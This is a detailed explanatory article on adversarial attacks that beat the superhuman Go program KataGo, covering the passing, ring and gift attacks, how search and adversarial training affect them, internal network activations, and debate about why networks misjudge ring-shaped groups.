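This is a good model of KataGo without search, but it underestimates a KataGo that does search. An exact model would run KataGo's full search at each of its turns in the adversary's tree. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, an adversary with 600 visits would have to examine about 2.5 million positions per move, so Wang and colleagues mostly used the model without search. The adversary lost some games because of this simplification. Against a KataGo with a million visits, it lost nine of 50 games, and in five of those it had reached a winning position before making a mistake. When it simulated part of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions, in some cases with only 10 simulated visits.

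A network with random parameters loses almost every game to a strong opponent, so it learns very little from the results, although KataGo's ownership and score targets still help. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary against weak victims first and moved to a stronger one whenever it won more than half of its games. The longer of their two training runs had 28 stages. The adversary first played an early six-block version of KataGo, then stronger versions up to the strongest one without search. It then played that version with search, at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072 visits, and had to win 75% of its games to advance.

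### Two related attacks

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues developed a similar method at DeepMind, described in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). In game theory, the best response to a player is the strategy that scores highest against that player, and the player's exploitability is how much worse it does against that strategy than perfect play would. Calculating exploitability exactly requires searching the whole game tree, which is impossible in Go, so Timbers and colleagues trained a program to approximate the best response. Its search also uses the opponent's policy.

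The attack targeted a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that it won 90% of its Go games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits. The replica had never played a person or KataGo, and indirect comparisons place its strength anywhere from the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best of them. Because the replica may not have been superhuman, the result is weaker evidence about superhuman play.

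It is also unclear whether the replica had the same weakness as KataGo. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes the two exploits as distinct. But a commenter in the article's forum discussion noted that an early version of the DeepMind paper mentions a glitch in how the replica evaluated passes at the end of the game. That glitch sounds much like the first weakness Wang and colleagues found in KataGo.

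In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues attacked single positions instead of playing whole games. They added one or two stones to positions from real games, usually inside territory that one player already controlled, and used a strong program with 800 simulations per move to check that each stone was as useless as a pass. In one position, Black's best move is E1, which kills many white stones. After the researchers added stones on B19 and P1, KataGo with 50 simulations played E11 instead, saving four black stones but giving up far more. Its policy gave E1 such a low probability that the search did not discover the move's value.

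By adding two stones, this attack made KataGo with 50 simulations choose a losing move in 58% of the AlphaGo Zero self-play games tested. Amateur players who reviewed examples agreed in 90% of cases that the program's move was obviously inferior. But an opponent can't just add stones to the board. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, so the altered positions imply that KataGo has just made a pointless move. The attack found real mistakes, but it doesn't show that an opponent could cause them in a game.

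### The passing attack

Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary against six versions of KataGo, all playing without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest version, which without search plays at about the level of a top-100 European player.

The adversary surrounds one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board and places a few stones inside KataGo's area. Then it passes. KataGo passes too, which ends the game, and the adversary wins on points.

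Two people would have scored the same board as a win for KataGo, because they would have agreed that the opponent's stones in its area were dead and removed them before counting. The computer rules these games used, a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, don't let players agree on which stones are dead. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other color, so a single remaining enemy stone can keep a large area from counting. The rules remove some hopeless stones, but only where the surrounding groups would survive even if their owner passed on every turn. KataGo therefore had to keep playing until its area was secure.

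In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its network always put its chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a win by about 135 points on average, but KataGo was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

Lan and colleagues object that the adversary would lose under any realistic scoring. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these rules, among others, and that they had configured it to use them, with all its options for human-style play switched off. The losses are genuine under those rules. But the attack reveals little about KataGo's Go concepts, because it judges the scattered stones dead, as a person would, and its error is about when the game is over.

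A little search protects KataGo from this adversary. With eight visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of its games, and with 32 or more it lost none. Without search, even a crude program that played random legal moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the strongest network, usually because of White's extra points.

Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule that prevents KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves are inside territory it can't lose. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The rule hardly affected KataGo's strength, but it sometimes forced KataGo to move when both players should pass, because whoever moves first in a shared area loses their stones there. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, but it lost to KataGo without the rule.

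### How the ring attack developed

The second adversary started again from random parameters and trained against KataGo with the passing rule. The team doubted that the method would work and considered stopping, but they left the run going on idle processors, and the adversary's win rate jumped a few days later.

Wang and colleagues sampled games from different stages of the adversary's training. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was consistently beating the strongest KataGo without search. It led KataGo to build a large group with few liberties and left many of its own stones in atari nearby. KataGo often filled one of the group's last two liberties to connect some stones, and the adversary then captured the whole group by playing on the other. The group was usually not a ring. The trick almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits, because a short search revealed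 the danger.

From about 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly attacked rings. It began to consistently beat victims that used search only near 500 million steps, when it had learned to set traps that decided the outcome several moves before the capture.

### One game, move by move

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's collection of annotated games, describes a typical win. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, analyzed the game. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits and the passing rule, and a late but unfinished version of the adversary played White with 600 visits.

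1. **Moves 1–9.** White opens badly. By move 9, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 90%, and a strong human player would also prefer Black.
2. **Move 20.** White begins a small group in one quarter of the board that players would normally consider dead. Elsewhere it stays mostly near the edges and leaves the center to Black.
3. **Moves 74–188.** White uses the "dead" stones to begin an encirclement. The black stones around them join into a closed ring in the upper left, and White gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
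4. **Move 189.** Black can still save the ring with a simple move and win by a huge margin. KataGo plays on a different point, and the ring is lost.
5. **Moves 190–298.** The game continues, but Black has no way back. White wins by 83.5 points.

Pelrine thinks even someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the saving move. To find it, a player has to notice that the ring is in a race and compare liberties.

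In a hypothetical ending, it is Black's turn, and a black ring without eyes has three liberties left, two outside and one inside. The white group inside has two eyes, so Black can't capture it. But Black can escape by capturing an outside chain of white stones that also has three liberties, none shared with the ring.

| After | Black attacks the chain at once | Black first plays elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
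| Start | Ring 3, chain 3 | Ring 3, chain 3 |
| Black's move | Ring 3, chain 2 | Ring 3, chain 3 |
| White's move | Ring 2, chain 2 | Ring 2, chain 3 |
| Black's move | Ring 2, chain 1 | Ring 2, chain 2 |
| White's move | Ring 1, chain 1 | Ring 1, chain 2 |
| Black's move | Black captures the chain | Ring 1, chain 1 |
| White's move | | White captures the ring |

If Black makes the mistake of playing a single move elsewhere, the result reverses, even though the ring still has three liberties at that point. A player who thinks the ring is safe has no reason to count liberties.

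In most of its losses, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until just before the capture. In one annotated game, played with 4,096 visits, KataGo's estimate fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250, then was back above 99% at move 254. It was below 1% again by move 266, rose to 99% at move 268, and dropped below 1% for good at move 272, one move before the adversary captured the ring. The adversary's estimates change much more slowly, so a network can evaluate these positions more steadily than KataGo does.

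### Win rates and cost

The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these matches.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The results without the passing rule show that the attack doesn't depend on a side effect of that rule. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at about 128 visits. At ten million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

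More search helps KataGo, but the last two rows cover only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance. To finish those games in reasonable time, the researchers ran many parts of KataGo's search in parallel, which tends to make it slightly weaker for the same number of visits.

A test on individual positions suggests that more search helps KataGo. Pelrine chose ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each that KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

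The adversary adapted to stronger search. Wang and colleagues compared 25 of its wins against KataGo with 1,600 visits and 25 against KataGo with ten million. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves after with ten million. A capture that is further off is harder for a search to detect. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it did not find a saving move even with a billion.

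Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of computation on a single V100 graphics processor, at most 14% of the 15,881 or more that KataGo's training took. Most of the adversary's computation was used to run KataGo's search in the later stages of training. The adversary played fewer than 2% as many training games as KataGo had. An earlier version of the adversary used 7.6% as much computation as KataGo's training and already won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and the passing rule.

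The amount of computation needed to find a weakness is a useful measure of how serious it is. Timbers and colleagues note that a chess program that loses only to one very clever line is, by the formal definition, as exploitable as one that always resigns, so they suggest also considering how much training it takes to find the exploit. The passing attack took about 20 days of computation, or 0.13% of KataGo's total, and the ring attack took more than a hundred times as much. This may be why nobody is known to have used the ring attack in the years since KataGo's release in 2019, despite the program's popularity with professionals and amateurs. The ring attack has also been harder to remove, since Tseng and colleagues beat later versions of KataGo that had trained on ring positions.

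### A specific blind spot

An opponent could beat KataGo 97.3% of the time simply by being better at Go. By the Elo formula, that win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points over a program already stronger than any person.

But the ring adversary loses to beginners. Tony Wang, a novice player on the research team, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games, according to the project's page *Human games*. He also beat the passing adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time. The researchers let the public play the ring adversary on the Go server KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice level on a scale that runs from 30 kyu up to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 9 dan.

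In its games against people, the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, which put it at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have changed the results much, because the attack often fails even against other versions of KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the best professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. No single scale of playing strength can describe these results, so the adversary must be exploiting something particular to KataGo.

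The adversary's games on smaller boards suggest that the ring causes KataGo's losses. The adversary wins only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points, and it builds rings only on those sizes. In each of ten games that it lost on the full board, it had set up a ring or a near-ring. In four, it missed a chance to capture the ring, and in the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement. KataGo's moves in those six games could have been ordinary for a player with a large lead, so they aren't good evidence that KataGo noticed the danger.

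### Other programs

Wang and colleagues then ran the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won eight of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and five of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so it mispredicted many of its opponents' moves.

These rates are low, but a novice-level player should almost never beat such programs. In the forum discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team calculates that a player who scored 3.5% against the world's top-ranked player would rank in the top 250. According to the same comment, the adversary's wins against both programs came from capturing rings.

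The low rates are more likely due to the adversary having learned KataGo's habits in detail than to the other programs judging rings better. KataGo's creator entered ring positions into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent replication of AlphaZero, and reports in that discussion that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. The adversary is losing while it builds its trap, and many natural moves by the opponent would spoil the plan. An experienced player in the discussion of the article by Gleave and colleagues observes that the adversary guards mainly against the moves KataGo tends to choose. Leela Zero may play a different move for unrelated reasons and escape without detecting the threat.

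These programs share the error, so it is not an accident of one training run. But they all learned by self-play and use convolutional networks, so the comparison can't separate the effects of self-play and network design.

### People who learned the attack

Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used the method himself, without computer help during play. The Financial Times describes him as one level below the top amateur rank. On KGS he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, the strongest program available on the server at the time. JBXKata005 was a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. Pelrine also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

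Pelrine also won when the program started with three, five and nine extra stones on the board. With a nine-stone advantage, a human professional would be almost certain to beat any opponent. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each program used 100,000 visits, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero when it used 4,096 visits.

In one of the games against JBXKata005, Pelrine had the frame of the ring in place by move 41 and had loosely surrounded the ring by move 133. At move 189 the ring still had several liberties but could no longer escape. The program resigned only after Pelrine captured the ring, almost 40 moves later.

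*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* explains how strong players can use the method. The player makes a small group inside the program's territory, with barely enough room for two eyes, and lets the program surround it. Meanwhile, the player loosely surrounds the program's stones from outside and then begins to fill their liberties. The race may look hopeless for the player, but the program often plays elsewhere instead of defending. Others have since used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Fine Art, a strong Chinese program.

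People who carry out the plan usually close off every escape once they have a winning position. The adversary often leaves one open, apparently because KataGo so rarely took advantage during training. But most people build the ring less reliably than the adversary, since they haven't practiced against KataGo for a million games.

The human wins also show that the adversary does not depend on an exact arrangement of stones that happens to confuse KataGo's network, as the added stones did in the positions of Lan and colleagues. Pelrine could apply the idea in new games, against different programs and from handicap positions the adversary had never encountered. He took a general plan from its games and could express it in ordinary Go terms: surround a ring, count its liberties and capture it before the program defends.

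## Why KataGo misjudges ring-shaped groups

Pelrine's plan works because KataGo rates a ring as safe when an amateur can see it is in danger. One suspected cause is the network's convolutions, which pass information only between neighboring points. Another is self-play, in which large rings rarely appear. Experiments suggest that a network without convolutions can make the same error, and so can one trained on human games.

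### How a person judges a ring

A player can judge a ring in the same way as any other group:

1. Follow the touching stones and stop on returning to the first one.
2. Count every liberty once, whether it lies inside or outside the ring.
3. Count the eyes in the same way. With two, the ring is alive.
4. If there are fewer than two, compare the ring's liberties with those of the enemy groups inside and around it. The ring can survive by capturing one of them first.

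The closed shape matters only in the first step, when the player must recognize the starting point. Tseng and colleagues trained adversaries that build rings of different sizes around inner groups of different shapes. They report that an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time by capturing the small group inside before the ring runs out of liberties.

KataGo gives itself a high chance of winning games that it goes on to lose to the ring adversary. Wang and colleagues measured the error as −ln p, where p is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. The error is 0.69 if KataGo rates the game as even, and 4.6 if it loses after estimating a 99% chance of winning. In the games it lost, its average error stayed well above the level of ordinary self-play until about 40 to 50 moves before the end. KataGo's estimate often collapses only one move before the ring is captured,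 which is consistent with this timing because play can continue long after the capture. KataGo was using 4,096 visits, so its search had not corrected the network's error.

### Why more search helps only partly

A search that reaches the capture should reveal the error, because a board without the ring is easy to evaluate. But if the network rates the ring as safe, its policy is unlikely to favor moves that attack or rescue it, and the network still assigns a high value to every position before the capture.

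Suppose the adversary needs four more moves to capture the ring, and a tenth of the search passes that reach each of those turns try the right move. Then only about one pass in 10,000 reaches the capture. If the adversary needs six moves, about one pass in a million does. Once a pass reaches the capture, the search sends more passes down that line because of the value it found there, but until then it has found no sign of danger.

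Wang and colleagues gave KataGo more visits in two sets of positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits. The first set is the ten positions described earlier. The second is six positions from other games, in which the capture came only three moves after the mistake.

| Visits | Winning move preferred, first set (of 10) | Winning move preferred, three moves from capture (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
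| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

In the last of the six positions, KataGo still chose the wrong move with a million visits and found the right one with 2.5 million. The sequence is only three moves long, which is very short for a Go program, so the network must have been steering the search away from it.

These positions are better evidence about search than win rates are. With more visits, KataGo might win more often because the adversary predicts its moves less accurately, or because KataGo happens to build fewer rings. An older version of the adversary lost more games as KataGo's visits increased, but won all its games when it simulated KataGo's full search. Some of the apparent benefit of search therefore came from the adversary's poor predictions.

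An attacker can also lengthen the gap between the decisive mistake and the capture. Tseng and colleagues note that in ring attacks this gap can be almost any number of moves, so no fixed amount of search is sure to be enough. KataGo misplayed five positions even with a billion visits.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing KataGo's activations on pairs of nearly identical boards, without search. In one pair, from a game between KataGo and a person, changing the color of a single stone breaks the ring. The change affects the score by at most one point and does not alter the best moves or any group's liberties or life-and-death status. Yet many KataGo networks evaluated the two boards very differently.

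In layer 25 of about 40, the activations for the two boards were fairly similar, but in layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in a pair of boards that the researchers had built by hand. In a third pair, where the ring was alive, the difference was fainter but still visible. In a control pair, where the ring was already broken on both boards, moving a stone produced no unusual difference in these channels.

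Wang and colleagues also compared the attacked network with a later one that had trained on ring positions. On the same board, the two networks differed most visibly in the layer 26 channels that had also changed when the ring was broken. Further training had changed the activations there in much the same way.

This links the channels to the misjudgment but doesn't locate the cause. Wang and colleagues warn that layer 26 may only be where the effect is strongest. Among nine versions of the network, those trained on rings began to diverge from the others after about layer 11, and the difference was clear around layers 16 to 22. The researchers suggest that the misjudgment arises in these later layers, perhaps around layer 21. But training can also correct an early error by changing how later layers respond to it, so the error may begin before the layers where the networks diverge.

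The whole-board pattern is another reason for caution. A convolution can spread a local difference only to neighboring points, but KataGo's global pooling can spread it across the board at once. The channels in layer 26 may therefore be spreading an evaluation of the ring that earlier layers had already computed.

It is also unclear whether the channels indicate that a ring is closed or that a group is safe. The difference is smaller for the living ring, which slightly favors safety because a false signal of safety adds less when the group is already safe, but this evidence comes from one pair of boards. A stronger test would replace the channels' activations with those from the broken ring and check whether KataGo's evaluation changes, as Du did when studying ladders in Leela Zero. Wang and colleagues only compared activations, so they did not show that these channels cause the misjudgment.

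### A local rule for counting liberties

David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the forum discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. Because convolutions work locally, a network might count liberties by passing partial totals along a group. At each stone, it would add that stone's liberties to the total arriving from one side and pass the sum on to the other. It would do this in both directions and add up the totals arriving at each stone.

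Suppose a ring of 16 stones has three liberties, each next to a different stone. Now consider a stone that touches none of them. If a gap breaks the ring elsewhere, the totals arriving from the two sides add up to three, which is correct. If the ring is closed, the totals have no end to stop at. After 16 steps, each has gone all the way around and contains all three liberties, so the stone receives six. As the totals keep circulating, the count keeps growing:

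| Steps | Liberties counted, broken ring | Liberties counted, closed ring |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 6 |
| 32 | 3 | 12 |
| 48 | 3 | 18 |

The attacked network has 40 blocks with two convolutions each, enough for about 80 steps. If such a ring were in a race with a white chain and each had three liberties, a network using this rule could count 12 or more liberties for the ring against three for the chain, and play elsewhere.

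A correct method has to keep track of which points it has already counted. Wu compares the problem to a common programming mistake, in which code that explores a network works on branching shapes but fails on loops because it doesn't record where it has been. The simpler rule, which keeps no such record, would give correct answers in almost all Go games, so training would do little to replace it. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble because they occur constantly and a few layers can detect the whole shape.

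When Wu edited positions to break the ring but keep the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgment usually disappeared. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were outside it or shared with the inner group. One objection in the post was that this might not be the whole explanation, because KataGo solves other problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this points to the ring itself as the cause. He was more than 70% confident in the general account, including the scarcity of rings in training.

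The edited positions are good evidence that the closed shape triggers the error, but they don't show that the network adds up liberties in this way. KataGo's input already marks stones with one, two or three liberties, which is one difficulty for that explanation. In the six positions where the capture came three moves after the mistake, the players could have filled at most three liberties in those moves, so the input contained the ring's exact liberty count right after the mistake. KataGo still missed the danger with 5,000 visits.

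Double counting could still affect a broader estimate of safety, such as the fighting liberties that Wu expects strong networks to track. The same rule could also count an eye twice, once from each direction, so that a ring with one eye would appear to have two and be permanently safe.

Researchers could test this rule by comparing rings of different lengths. In the same number of steps, totals complete fewer laps of a long ring than of a short one, so the network should rate a ring of 40 stones as less safe than a ring of 16 if both have three liberties. If its evaluations did not depend on length in this way, literal double counting would be less plausible.

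KataGo also has trouble with some large structures that are not rings. Wang and colleagues built a position in which Black can win by joining several separate columns of stones and then capturing a large white group. Whenever White plays between two columns, Black only has to connect them immediately. KataGo, playing both sides, lost as Black 40% of the time. The researchers suspect the plan is difficult because Black must play many moves without a single mistake. Double counting around a loop would not explain this failure, so double counting may be only one of several problems KataGo has with large groups.

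### Networks without convolutions

If the difficulty comes from passing information between neighboring points, a network that can connect distant points directly should do better. The team behind the ring attack first tried convolutions with larger kernels, which combine numbers from a wider area in each step, but the problem did not improve. However, these networks learned from games played by older versions of KataGo, so they may have picked up the error from the data.

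Tseng and colleagues ran a cleaner test with a vision transformer. This network divides the board into patches of 2 by 2 points, and each layer can pass information between any two patches, however far apart. It used the same inputs and outputs as KataGo but learned only from its own self-play. The researchers started with four layers, then moved to eight and sixteen, training each larger network on the smaller ones' games before it continued with self-play.

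By one estimate, the final transformer network plays at about the level of the best people when it uses 32,768 visits. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The original ring adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After additional training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

The project's page *Vision transformer* describes one of these wins. The adversary's inner group was in place by move 49, and the transformer completed a ring around it at move 248. At move 255 the transformer captured the inner group, which would normally remove the danger, but the adversary played back into the empty space and formed a new inner group. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, which the adversary captured at move 335. Pelrine also beat the transformer with a ring attack without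 computer help.

The transformer has only sixteen layers, so it might have been too shallow to follow a large ring. To check this, Tseng and colleagues built a ring on an 11×11 board, where distances are shorter. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the transformer put White's chance of winning at 79.9% on average. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the estimate for the closed ring was 6.5%. The error on this smaller board makes insufficient depth a less likely explanation, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it.

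They also trained a small convolutional network in the same way. The adversary trained against the transformer beat this network too, so it was not exploiting a weakness specific to transformers. Both networks became vulnerable early in training, and more so as they grew stronger. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which may mean that transformers are slightly more resistant.

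Weak networks resist the attack better, but they may not understand rings any better. Wang and colleagues found that an early KataGo network often escaped a related attack by playing many defensive moves, some of them unnecessary. They compare the network to a human beginner who can't tell whether a defense is needed, and so defends.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutions do not cause the ring weakness. Their experiment shows that a network without convolutions can have the weakness, but it doesn't rule out Wu's local rule as an explanation. A transformer can pass information across the board, but it still has to learn which stones belong to the same group and avoid counting anything twice. Like a convolutional network, it could learn a rule that works for branching groups and fails on loops. Before this test, Wu had said he did not know whether a transformer would do better.

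Other evidence suggests that network design does affect how serious the problem is. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared a ten-block convolutional network with a hybrid in which three of the ten blocks are transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games by strong human players on the Tygem server. They tested both networks on 24 games in which the adversary had built a ring against KataGo.

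| Test | Convolutional network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error in predicting who will own the ring | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Games lost to the adversary from ring positions | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in predicting whether a ladder works | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The ownership prediction runs from −1 for White to 1 for Black, so a confident wrong answer has a squared error of 4. If every prediction were either exactly right or confidently wrong, the two networks would be wrong about 65% and 27% of the time, close to the shares of games they lost. The improvement on ladders also suggests the transformer blocks help the network use distant information.

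However, the adversary had trained against KataGo, not the hybrid. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost few games to the original adversary, but lost many more after the adversary had trained against it. The hybrid judges these rings much better than the convolutional network does, but an adversary trained against the hybrid might find other rings that it misjudges.

### Rare positions and shared errors

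Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation, since convolutions have been ruled out as a necessary cause and both players in self-play make the same errors. If both rate large rings as safe, neither has a reason to attack or defend one, so the ring usually survives and the training data support the high evaluation.

A simpler possibility is that the network is trained on too few examples of rings. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. At that rate, the 4.2 million games of KataGo's 2019 run would have contained at most about 4,200, and the result would have depended on judging the ring correctly in only some of them. After the developers added a small share of ring positions to self-play, KataGo's predictions for many rings changed sharply within two months, which supports Wu's view that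 such positions had been too rare.

The same explanation fits the transformer's one loss to a professional. Ryan Li beat it after it misplayed the Flying Dagger, a very complicated opening sequence in the corner. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed this sequence, until its developers added positions from it to the training games. The transformer reached professional strength through self-play, but its training did not include those positions.

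Ju and colleagues' convolutional network, which learned from human games, also misjudged most of the rings, so the error does not require self-play. Strong human players know how to count a ring's liberties, but their games contain few examples for a network to learn from. According to Wu, a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play and usually makes the Go news. A shortage of examples could therefore explain the error in both kinds of network, although the human-trained network was small and may have misjudged the rings partly because it was weak.

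The local rule and the lack of examples could both contribute to the error. Networks may misjudge rings in particular because a local rule double counts around loops, and training may not correct the error because rings are rare. Self-play could make rings even rarer, or make them less likely to decide a game when they do occur.

Researchers could separate these effects. They could search KataGo's public self-play games for large rings and count how often the owner lost one. They could also train several copies of the same network with different shares of ring positions to find out how many examples it needs. To isolate the effect of self-play, they could train another copy against varied opponents while keeping the number of ring positions the same. If that copy judged rings correctly and an ordinary self-play copy did not, errors shared by the two players in self-play would be a more likely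 cause than a lack of examples.

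## Whether more training teaches KataGo the concept

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, soon after Wang and colleagues showed that it misjudges them. The results of that training bear on a dispute about what KataGo had learned beforehand. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, counts the ring error as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the researcher John Wentworth. The hypothesis holds that different learners tend to converge on the same concepts. Go has few basic ideas, and liberties and living groups are among the most basic, so the post's author had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors would learn both robustly.

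One commenter describes possible concepts as a continuous range, in which any concept has countless neighbors that differ from it only slightly. If the hypothesis is right, every learner converges on one of a few concepts instead of a near neighbor. KataGo seems to have learned a near neighbor of the human concept. Its judgment of groups agrees with the human concept in almost all ordinary play, but the difference is enough for a much weaker opponent to win.

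Another commenter had the opposite intuition, that the attack supports the hypothesis. One possible reason, based on the discussion, is that people can describe the adversary's plan in terms of living groups and capturing races. The adversary could have won instead with reasonable-looking moves that happened to provoke bad replies, with no strategy a person could identify.

Wu argues in the same discussion that a network could learn either the human way of counting liberties or the running total that double counts around a ring. Counting each point once is more elegant mathematically, but the running total takes less memory to compute. Since the two methods rarely give different results in ordinary games, a small difference in how easily a network learns them can determine which one it learns. If Wu is right, the dispute depends partly on whether "natural" means mathematically simple or easy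 for a particular kind of network to compute.

The post does not settle how serious the error is. KataGo might almost have the human concept, with one or two bugs that further training could remove, or it might misjudge so many kinds of position that a new adversary could always find another.

### Training on ring positions

Games that started from ring positions made up at most a few tenths of a percent of KataGo's self-play, and the early gains were uneven. Wu, posting as lightvector in the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, wrote that the latest network understood these positions much better, but mostly when the capture was not many moves away. This is because search can find a capture two or three moves away, so the network first learns that those positions are lost. A search from a slightly earlier position can then reach one that the network already judges correctly, so later networks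 learn to recognize the capture from earlier positions. Wu thought an attacker who settled the outcome long before the capture could probably still win.

According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, the original adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games against KataGo's May 2023 network, even though KataGo played without search. Tseng and colleagues report that it never beat the December 2023 network. But after researchers trained the adversary further against the newer networks, it won again.

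| KataGo network | Ring adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before ring training | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Original | 1 (no search) | 5.9% |
| May 2023 | Retrained for this network | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained for this network | 100,000 | 17.5% (7 of 40 games) |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained again | 65,536 | 27% |
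| May 2024 | The December 2023 adversary, unchanged | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Retrained for this network | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Retrained for this network | 65,536 | 56% |

KataGo improved sharply against a fixed adversary. In February 2024 its developers added positions from the December 2023 adversary to the training data, and by May that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The retrained adversaries' win rates at 4,096 visits rise from 47% to 65% to 75%, but these figures don't show that ring training made KataGo worse, because each pairs a different network with a different adversary, and the adversaries' training varied in length and method.

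This second repair was also faster than the first, which had taken several hundred million training steps. KataGo may have built on what it had already learned about rings. But the December 2023 adversary was also easier to defend against, because it almost always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier training on rings had left KataGo with fewer weaknesses, which led the adversary to a narrower method.

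The adversary for the May 2024 network builds a larger, elongated ring. Developing it from the May 2023 adversary took 293 days of computation on one V100 graphics processor, compared with about 8,000 for KataGo's training between December 2023 and May 2024. The researchers stopped the run while the win rate was still rising. The new adversary also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the adversary trained for that network. The older network had evidently misjudged large rings too, but the earlier adversary had not found this error. One adversary's low win rate is therefore weak evidence of how many errors remain.

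A game on the project's page *Positional adversarial training* suggests that KataGo had gained a partial grasp of rings. Pelrine, playing without computer help, beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. At move 277 he threatened to cut off and capture the tail of a ring. KataGo would have lost the entire ring by connecting the tail, and it avoided doing so. Pelrine captured the tail, but KataGo was still well ahead and could have saved the rest of the ring by capturing part of the group inside. It played elsewhere, Pelrine filled another liberty, and KataGo lost the ring. KataGo makes the same mistake with 4,096 visits.

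This win took Pelrine more than 20 attempts. When he copied the larger ring instead, he beat the same network on his third attempt, with KataGo using 4,096 visits.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, from before it learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 network. The resulting program won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits. The researchers call its method the gift attack because KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit.

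The attack depends on the superko rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position. In a simplified version, KataGo has a stone on the middle of three points in a row, and the two outer points are empty. The adversary's stones surround the first two points, and KataGo's surround the third.

1. KataGo plays on the first point. It now has two connected stones, whose only liberty is the third point.
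2. The adversary plays on the third point and captures both stones.
3. KataGo would like to play on the middle point and capture the stone that the adversary has just placed. But this would leave one KataGo stone in the middle and both outer points empty, exactly as before the gift, so the rule forbids it.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary fills the middle point, which connects its new stone and turns the first point into an eye.

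If the adversary's group already has another eye, it is now alive, although KataGo could have left it dead by playing on the third point instead of the first. The gift makes no sense even without the superko rule, because the recapture would only return KataGo to the position it started from.

In one game with 512 visits, KataGo offered such a gift at move 206, when it was harmless, and did so several more times. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board. KataGo's gift at move 344 then brought a large dead group back to life. KataGo still seemed ahead, but another gift on the left side at move 366 lost the game.

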